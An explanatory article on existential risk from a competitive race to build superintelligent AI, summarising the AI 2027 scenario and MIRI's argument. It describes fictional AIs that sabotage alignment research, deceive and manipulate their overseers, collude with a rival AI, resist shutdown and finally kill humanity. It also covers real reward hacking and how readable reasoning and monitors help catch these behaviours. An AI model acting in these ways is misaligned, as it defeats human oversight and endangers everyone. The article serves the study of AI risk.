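# Existential risk from a race to build superintelligent AI

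## Superintelligence, existential risk and the companies competing to build it

Existential risk from a race to build superintelligent AI is the possibility that competition between AI developers, or between the countries that host them, leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Making a very capable AI system safe takes time and money, and a developer with a rival close behind may spend less of both on safety. The harm this could do depends on how hard such a system is to make safe and how close the rivals are.

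### Definitions

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The models on sale in December 2026 fall short of it, since they still do some kinds of work worse than a skilled person, but companies are aiming for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is setting its sights on "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how a race might unfold, quotes his remark.

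The US government now uses "superintelligence" much more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, according to the text of the order in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. It can therefore include software such as spam filters in federal documents written after that date.

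An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In the second case, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer change course. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, uses the related term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Experts differ widely on how likely that is. Some consider extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

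A system is misaligned if it has goals or dispositions that differ from those its developers tried to give it. An AI's "goals" here are the outcomes its behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not it is conscious. Misalignment is the cause of catastrophe most often discussed in this debate, but obedient AI could also lead to one. *AI 2027* points out that a small group in full control of superintelligent systems could use them to seize and keep power.

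According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned AI system could escape control only if it were also able to undermine its overseers and people deployed it somewhere with enough access to do damage. Competition most clearly affects deployment. A company that expects a lasting advantage from moving first has a reason to grant its systems wide permissions early and to skimp on safeguards that are slow or expensive to build.

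### How developers train a model

The AI models discussed here are neural networks. Each one consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers set the weights through a process called training rather than writing them by hand.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and has it predict what comes next. Given "Pleased to meet", the network should produce "you". When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. This stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about what the text describes,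 and the network learns it during this stage.

A network at this point can continue a document in almost any author's voice, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. To make it one, the developer does post-training, which starts by showing the model examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. People may rate the answers, but in mathematics and programming the scoring can be automatic, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. Companies also write a document of rules and principles describing how they would like the model to behave, and train it towards that description.

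Developers train a model by rewarding certain outputs, but several quite different arrangements of its weights may earn the reward equally well. Suppose a company rewards honest answers but can verify only some of them. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only where someone can check would get identical scores, so the training would not favour one over the other.

Experiments have produced both expected kinds of failure, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing. Researchers trained AI systems on human feedback about their answers, and the systems became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always leaving the coin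 in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both results. They come from small systems with trivial stakes, so they show that such failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they would happen in a model that knew far more about what its developers meant.

A developer can see every number in a finished model's weights, but the numbers are unlabelled, and interpretability, the field that tries to make sense of them, cannot yet reliably identify the model's goals. *AI 2027* compares the developer's position to a psychologist's. Staff watch how the model behaves in situations they can set up, form a theory about what causes the behaviour, and use it to guess how the model would behave in situations they cannot set up. They can report that the model seems to follow the written rules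 so far. This method is less reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested, and current models often can.

### What safety measures cost

"Safety measures" is a loose phrase, and the things it covers draw on different resources.

| Measure | What it involves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | Research and training meant to give a model the intended goals | Researchers' time, and computing power that could otherwise go into a more capable model |
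| Testing | Finding out what a model can do, and how it behaves, before anyone relies on it | Delay before release or internal use, and computing power for the tests |
| Monitoring | Watching what models do as they work, including any reasoning they write out | Computing power, and slower work wherever a person has to approve an action |
| Security | Keeping model weights and research secrets from thieves, including foreign intelligence services | Staff time, and slower research when fewer people can reach the models |
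| Outside oversight | Letting independent evaluators or officials inspect models and company practices | Secrecy, and the time of the staff who answer questions |
| Readiness to halt | Being able and willing to stop training or using a model on evidence of danger | Little until the day comes, then some or all of the company's lead |

Competition discourages some safety measures more than others. Some alignment work pays for itself, because customers will not buy a model that ignores instructions. Security protects a company's lead as well as the public, since a rival that steals the model's weights can catch up quickly. A company under pressure has more reason to resist measures that only delay it or expose it to scrutiny.

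Outside oversight is the best-documented case of the second sort. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, roughly the same access as its own risk staff, but did not let them see the architecture of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, explains that the information a company most wants to keep from competitors may be the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic also considers details of its computing power and training commercially sensitive. That makes it hard for outsiders to work out what share of its resources goes to safety.

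Halting development requires the greatest sacrifice. In *AI 2027*, the executives and officials who must decide whether to stop would lose personal power as well as the project's lead if they did. A milder alternative is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

### Two races

The scenario describes "twin arms races", one among American companies and one between the United States and China. The companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and the prestige of having the best model, while the two states compete for military and economic power. A US law could hold every American developer to the same rule, so that none would lose ground to another by obeying it. No comparable authority governs both the United States and China, so they would have to reach an agreement and find ways to verify each other's compliance.

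American policy treats the second race as real. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June executive order says the order aims partly to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation". The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the country's lead partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". Washington also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Neither these policies nor the existence of ambitious Chinese companies shows that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence.

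The race between the United States and China and the race between AI companies intensify each other. After a strong Chinese release in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, which made rivalry with China a reason to constrain American companies less. Chinese developers also put direct commercial pressure on American ones. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the average cost of a task in one set of tests as $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 on Kimi K3 from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, and $0.04 on the best system from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

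### Who is competing, and how far apart they are

A frontier developer is a company building the most capable models of its time. In December 2026, the leading ones are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also competing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was taking too little account of the risks (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). Anthropic now helps set the pace of development. The main Chinese competitors are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax.

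The leading American companies sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep private. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, which makes the gap between the two groups fairly easy to track. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index of capability tests and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

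These figures fluctuate. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, as it will until a better open-weight model appears. Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported on a study by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models. The study put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so public scores may make the trailing models look closer than they are.

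A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The estimates above instead measure how long ago the leader had the rival's present capability, and the two figures differ if one side is improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, using METR's data on the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. It has this length doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months then means that closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If both trends hold, open models would reach the closed models' present level in (4.4/5.5) × 3.9 months, or about 3.1 months.

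It may also overestimate how independent the followers are. American companies complain that Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a cheap way to approach the leader, but it requires a stronger model to copy, so a developer that depended on it could stay three months behind indefinitely without being able to take the lead. For public models in late 2026, a Chinese lag of roughly three to seven months fits most of the recent estimates.

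The companies' unreleased models are harder to compare. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the risk assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two rivals reached these results within months of each other, which suggests that they are close, though neither will publish exact dates. The leading American companies therefore have stronger models than the ones in Raschka's comparison. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the gap between public models.

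### Four answers

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about where the danger lies. In *AI 2027*, racing makes catastrophe likely because a rival a few months behind pushes the leader to continue despite signs that its AI is misaligned. Others think even a careful, unhurried developer would fail, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the goals they intend. A third group, with much support in Washington and the AI companies, thinks falling behind is more dangerous than racing, because someone less careful or more hostile would then control the most powerful systems. Still others expect society to keep control of advanced AI because it will spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct failures.

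## The AI 2027 authors' case: a close race takes away the option to stop

*AI 2027* gives the fullest version of the argument that racing makes catastrophe likely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material to make it more readable.

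In 2021, Kokotajlo published a similar year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that most of it came true. Among the misses he lists, American limits on chip exports to China arrived in 2022, two years earlier than forecast, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda never happened. This is a good record, but it covers a period in which AI contributed little to its own development, while the new scenario is mostly about what happens once AI contributes a lot.

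The authors wrote the story in order, starting in mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next. Many times, they reached an ending, discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. This process led them to the race ending. They added the slowdown ending later to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point.

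They offer *AI 2027* as a forecast, "not a recommendation or exhortation". They think slowing down is the better of the two choices in the story, but reject much of what the characters do in both endings.

A long story can be improbable even if each step is plausible. Ten steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, will all happen only about 11% of the time. The authors accept that their scenario is one of many possible futures. It is therefore better evidence of how a race could end in catastrophe than of how likely that is.

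### From faster research to unreadable reasoning

The leading American developer in the story is a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its main Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. OpenBrain tries to widen its lead by building models that are especially good at AI research, then using each model to help build the next.

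AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help.

| Date in the story | Model | Progress multiplier | Its role at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Writes code under close supervision |
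| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Works in teams, each managed by a human researcher |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Writes code better and faster than the best engineers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Does most of the research, with some human direction |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outperforms every human at AI research |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the amount of work the models do. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the authors equate to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as usual, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and extra programming brings diminishing returns. The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which produces about half of AI progress, so at a multiplier of 10, AI as a whole advances about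 five times as fast as usual.

China catches up by stealing OpenBrain's model. OpenBrain's security staff mostly cannot impose measures that would slow research, and its defences can stop criminal gangs but not a determined state. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights in fragments from about 25 servers, which takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called the theft of a leading American model "quite plausible".

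In March OpenBrain also gives up its best means of checking what its models are thinking. Models in 2025 solved hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which staff could read. These written steps carry little information, because the model picks each word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, which gives about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). OpenBrain lets Agent-3 feed its internal state, which consists of thousands of numbers, directly back into itself. This can carry over 1,000 times as much information. AI 2027 calls the result "neuralese". People cannot read it, so they have to ask the model to summarise its own thoughts.

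When they wrote the scenario, the authors knew of no leading company that used this technique in its best models. They thought the gains were still too small to justify less efficient training, and predicted this would change by April 2027. Developers could also lose readable reasoning in other ways, for instance by training models until their written thoughts looked acceptable to whoever checked them. If the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice. The authors say this would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

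### How training distorts the model's goals

OpenBrain's alignment training at first succeeds in giving the pre-trained model the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. OpenBrain then does much more reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks, which in AI 2027's account gradually distorts that character.

The model may come to interpret its principles more loosely, treating a convenient turn of phrase as honest enough, or its priorities may shift so that it accepts lying when a task requires it. AI 2027 also describes how a means can become an end. Suppose a model gathers resources and flatters people because doing so helps it to be a good assistant. Reasoning through that justification each time takes effort and earns no extra reward, so training gradually removes that step. The model keeps gathering resources, now as an end in itself.

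Honesty training does not reverse this, because graders can check only some of the model's claims. Early in its training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. It does this less often as training continues, but OpenBrain's staff cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-3 ends up misaligned but not hostile. It tries to look good to OpenBrain and has no larger plan. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through far more training. Other copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade its work, because people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-4 is more capable than Agent-3 and knows what will impress the weaker model. The goals that survive this training are to advance AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 regards OpenBrain's rules much as a chief executive might regard tiresome regulations. AI 2027 calls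 it adversarially misaligned because it understands that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and deliberately works against the company to achieve them.

AI 2027 presents this account as a best guess and acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on what goals such systems would have. It cites an early sign of part of this account. OpenAI researchers found that a model in training was cheating its grading system, and they caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The case supports the claim that training can reward the wrong behaviour, and it shows how useful readable reasoning is for catching that behaviour. But a model that cheats its grading system is far from one with long-term plans against its developer.

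### Caught, but without proof

Agent-4 quietly does bad work on the small share of alignment research that might expose it. In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team notices that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the intact model had been sabotaging the work. Detectors for internal patterns linked to deception also keep going off, though they are prone to false alarms. The team has also built deliberately misaligned models for testing and found that its methods could neither reliably fix such a model nor recognise one. These findings make it more plausible that Agent-4 has a hidden problem, but they do not prove it.

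The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would help design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is two months behind them, and they fear a pause would give China the lead and with it control of the future.

In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the only ways to preserve the American lead during a pause are sabotage, probably by military strikes, or a last-minute treaty with China. The story divides after OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more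 safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and now behaves more cautiously. Its main job is to design the next model, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about its research, Agent-4 pretends the subject is too complicated for them and gives confusing explanations.

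Agent-5 begins work inside the company in November. The older AIs meant to watch it are either obsolete or, in Agent-4's case, on its side. Agent-5 works out what evidence would lead the committee to trust it and what would alarm them, and makes sure they see only the first kind. DeepCent has now fallen three months behind, and China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders, who refused to stop in September because DeepCent was too close, now ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them.

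By the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and officers, and humans have probably lost their last realistic chance of keeping control. During 2028 Agent-5 enters the wider economy and the armed forces. It tells American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's AI gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month.

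China's AI is misaligned too, and the two systems secretly agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though the public believes it will serve humanity. Life is comfortable for a while. Most diseases are curable, poverty is gone, and people grow more trusting as the weeks pass without trouble.

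Consensus-1 fills the economic zones and parts of the ocean with factories, then expands into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

### The slowdown ending

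In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives the project about five times as much expertise. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, and the copies, unable to agree on a story, tell contradictory lies. The researchers piece together that Agent-4 had largely learned how to interpret neural networks and had hidden this so it could pass its own goals to its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

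The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and nobody trains its reasoning to look good. This makes it slower, with a progress multiplier of 20 when Agent-4 could have reached 70. It is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same, but staff can read what it is planning. They try many training methods and compare each resulting model's thoughts with the goals they intended. By January 2028, one of these methods has produced an aligned model, Safer-2.

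OpenBrain loses its lead because of this work. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government special powers over industry, to close the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. The other companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the combined project. This ends the race between American companies but not the one with China.

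That race still limits how careful OpenBrain can be. In February 2028 the President rejects a deal with China in favour of trying to win. In April the company develops Safer-4, a superintelligence. Some alignment researchers beg for more time to check it, because if it is misaligned they will find out too late. They do not get more time, since DeepCent is close behind, but Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

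DeepCent felt unable to slow down and chose an alignment method that was expected to reduce performance only slightly, but the method failed. In July its misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House, while China's leaders believe they are signing an ordinary peace treaty. Over the next few years poverty disappears and many diseases become curable. Around 2030 China's AI systems help bring down the Communist Party, and countries join a world government that the United States controls.

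An enlarged Oversight Committee controls the AI. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. *AI 2027* forecasts that most people in this future will be much better off than they would have predicted in 2025. By the definition used here, this outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if the committee and its successors never gave up their power and everyone else permanently lost any say in the future.

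Even this ending depends on unusually fast scientific progress. OpenBrain goes from catching a hostile AI to building an aligned one in about three months. In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said he thought the work would probably take more than a year. He allowed a few years for it even with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. On that view, a developer that made the right decision in October 2027 would probably still not finish before its rival caught up.

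### What a rival changes

The argument in AI 2027 depends on several pressures that might appear in any close race, some of which would exist even without a close race. It doesn't depend on the story's dates or its biological weapons.

Alignment is hard even without a race, but competition takes away the time developers need to solve it. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect the work to be slow. A clever misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to correct them, so developers could not rely on trial and error. They would probably make several major changes to how they build AI on the way to superintelligence, and might have to stop and redo work more than once. Safety would also take extra resources, just as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car. With Safer-1, for example, OpenBrain gives up more than two-thirds of its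 research speed in exchange for readable reasoning, a slowdown that a developer with no rival could accept for years.

Of all the steps in the scenario, the decision to overrule the safety team depends most on the race. If DeepCent had been five years behind, America could have frozen Agent-4 for six months and lost little of its lead, so moderate suspicion would have been enough to justify the freeze. With a two-month lead, the people who want to stop have to show that the danger is real, and Agent-4 is hiding the evidence they need. The decision-makers also have a motive apart from competition, since they would give up personal power by slowing down, and they refuse China's offer of a pause when their lead is growing. A larger lead makes it easier to stop, but the decision-makers still have to be willing to do it.

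Secrecy reduces the number of people who can make that choice. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and outside the company only a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. The company had promised to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it interprets "deployment" as public release, so the institute learns nothing. After the theft, the government requires security clearances, and some staff who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because managers think they might talk to the press. In the end, changing two votes on a committee of ten would be enough to switch the scenario from one ending to the other. Some of this secrecy would exist without a race. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies hide their research to protect their public image as well as to stay ahead.

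Companies would hand research over to AI even without competition, because AI is cheaper and better at the work. By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add, although removing them all would still halve the speed of research. A company without rivals could, however, test each model thoroughly before relying on it to build the next. The race matters more in OpenBrain's decision to give Agent-4 control of its cybersecurity. The company fears Chinese spies and Agent-4 is the best hacker available, so a system under suspicion guards the network on which people are investigating it.

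Rapid military deployment is hard to explain without a rival. In the race ending, commanders are uncomfortable letting machines act without human approval, but they agree because they think China is about to do it. Economic deployment would happen even without a rival because it is profitable. Both kinds of deployment become difficult to undo once officials depend on the AI's advice and it runs the factories. Critics doubt that an AI could turn this kind of access into control. The authors think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because the people it has to convince already want to use it.

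Power could become concentrated even without a race or a misaligned AI. Astral Codex Ten describes the likely result of successful alignment as "technofeudalism", with power held by a few dozen technology executives and members of the US government. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, some of these people privately consider training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them and partly because the AI's reasoning is readable, which would make a hidden loyalty easier to detect. A race increases the danger of concentrated power by giving the government a reason to combine rival projects into one.

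Fear of concentrated power also encourages people to race. *AI 2027* quotes an email, made public by a lawsuit, in which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk and Altman that the company's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He mentioned their concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, Kokotajlo said in an interview that the heads of the leading companies still fear a competitor could become a dictator by winning the race. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry even if they think hurrying is dangerous.

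### How confident the authors are

The authors were much less sure of the dates than the title suggests. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that could do all of a company's programming, but their median estimates were later. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile case, with about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. The team has revised its forecasts several times since. A two-month lead would create the same dilemma in 2035, though researchers would have had longer to work on alignment.

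AI 2027 treats its forecasts for the period after 2026 as much more speculative than its earlier ones, because from then on AI is changing the speed of its own development. It says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. It also compares predicting the strategy of an AI smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

The assumption that OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American competitors already looks doubtful, because several real companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are each one month behind OpenBrain, which leaves OpenBrain even less time to investigate a warning. But all three companies would be subject to American law, which could require them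 to stop together.

Kokotajlo's best-known estimate of the danger is 70%, but descriptions of what it covers vary slightly. In June 2024 the NZ Herald, reprinting a *New York Times* report, gave it as the chance that advanced AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm" humanity, which could include disasters from which humanity recovers. Sözcü, reporting on a later interview, quoted him as putting the chance of catastrophes such as human extinction at about 70% if the present course continues. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, adds that in a July 2026 interview Kokotajlo used the figure for a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control, with extinction as only one possibility. The figure is best read as roughly his probability of an existential catastrophe, which is higher than his probability of extinction.

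The number is a personal judgement rather than a calculation from the scenario, and forecasters have no record of similar events to check it against. Kokotajlo's more recent statements are consistent with it but less exact. He told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AIs were more likely than not to turn on us. In November 2026 he rejected the suggestion that everyone would probably be dead within a couple of years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his own prediction that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge by then unless companies slow down substantially.

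He would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments followed AI 2040: Plan A, his team's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Racing cannot explain the whole difference between 70% and 15%, because the plan would also give researchers about a decade to work on alignment and require companies to publish how they train their models.

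## The view that even a careful developer would fail

In *AI 2027*, the leading developer's main problem is a lack of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a few extra months or years would make little difference, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even working slowly. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025.

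The title omits a condition in the full thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes: the superintelligence must be built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. Soares put it slightly more softly in an interview with Persuasion, saying that the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, according to *The Problem* (2025), a statement of the institute's position. In October 2026 Soares said it was more than 50% likely that "we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. The figures are compatible because the second also depends on somebody building a superintelligence within ten years.

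### The argument

The case has four premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and do not understand what they have grown.
2. Training gives a system goals that nobody chose.
3. A superintelligence with almost any such goal would pursue it better by taking resources and control away from people.
4. The first serious failure would be final, so developers could not learn from it.

It follows that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will probably cause human extinction, however careful they are.

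Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, has compared designing a training algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares rank AI companies below the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of their book's online supplement. More care might have saved the operators, because physicists understood the reactor and the plant had safety manuals, which the operators neglected. AI companies have no such manual.

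The claim about unintended goals relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but most people do not want to do that above all else. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food, and those tastes served them well until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave an AI with similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted. These would no longer match the developers' aims once the AI was capable enough to have new options. The agent that ran to the coin's old position failed in this way. MIRI considers this problem more basic than the danger of choosing the wrong goal, because the choice matters only once a developer can reliably instil a goal.

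Evolution is only one case, and it differs from AI training. MIRI accepts that training finds solutions much less randomly than natural selection does. Developers can also examine a half-trained model, change the training and start again. The comparison shows that optimizing for a simple target can produce goals very different from that target, but not that a developer looking for the mismatch couldn't correct it.

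MIRI argues that such goals are dangerous even if the AI hates no one. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, yet it keeps working towards a win whatever the opponent does. An AI needs similar persistence to finish long projects in the real world, because they run into obstacles. Such an AI has reason to resist shutdown or retraining, since either could leave its goal unmet, and to gather resources, which help with nearly any goal. People use land and energy, and they might build a rival superintelligence. MIRI thinks a superintelligence might kill them to end that competition, or cover the planet with so much industry that it becomes too hot to live on.

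One objection from economics is that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, so a superintelligence might gain more from keeping people around. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking what the weaker side has. For example, people stopped giving horses food and shelter in exchange for work once they had cars.

To show how uneven a conflict with superintelligent AI would be, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal. In one week, they would do about 192 years' worth of thinking. MIRI concedes that the scientists' technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments.

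### Only one try

Engineers often get by without much theory. Metallurgists made useful alloys for centuries before anyone understood crystal structure, but they could discard a bad batch and make another. In the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that building a superintelligence is more like launching a space probe. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software from Earth, so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The faulty update had cut the link they needed to repair it. Developers would likewise lose their means of correcting errors if a superintelligence could prevent them from retraining it.

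Yudkowsky doubts that tests on weaker systems can remove this problem, because a weaker AI cannot take over and, if it reasons well, knows that it cannot. He compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to see whether they can be trusted with a billion.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, objects that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that developers must succeed on the first try that matters with the much less plausible claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before then. Yudkowsky denies holding the second. He points out that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. Examples from space probes cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which another commenter noted is about how much of what developers learn from weaker AI will still apply to a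 superintelligence.

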